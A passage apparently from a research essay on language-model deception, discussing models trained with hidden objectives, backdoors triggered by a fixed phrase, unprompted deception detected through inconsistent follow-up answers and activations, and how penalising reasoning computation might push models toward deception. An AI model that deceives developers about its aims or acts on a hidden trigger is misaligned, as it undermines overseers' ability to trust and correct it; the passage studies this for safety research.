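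A model that researchers train to pursue a hidden objective would be a closer test, since it could answer correctly while following another aim. Morales and colleagues leave such models to future work. How much computation the deception used would depend on how the researchers trained the model. A model that misbehaves whenever it sees a fixed phrase needs to do little more than recognise the phrase, whereas deception that arose unprompted might involve planning on every task, or might have come to use just as little computation.

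*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looked for deception in models that had not been told to lie. It treated inconsistency between an answer and the model's replies to follow-up questions as a sign of deception. Inconsistent answers were already visible in the activations at layer 11. They were rare on the simplest tasks and became more common as the tasks got longer. Ordinary confusion could explain some of this. But if models deceive more when the honest answer takes more work, a penalty on computation might encourage them to deceive.

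*Think Before You Lie* (2026) gives a more direct reason for this worry. It tested whether models recommended deception in moral dilemmas where honesty required varying degrees of sacrifice. Models that reasoned before answering were more likely to recommend honesty, and the effect grew with the length of the reasoning. Small perturbations could also reverse deceptive recommendations, which suggests that these were less stable than honest ones. Advising a user to lie is different from deceiving a developer about one's own aims. Still, a developer who penalises every reasoning token could cut short the reasoning that would have led a model to an honest answer.
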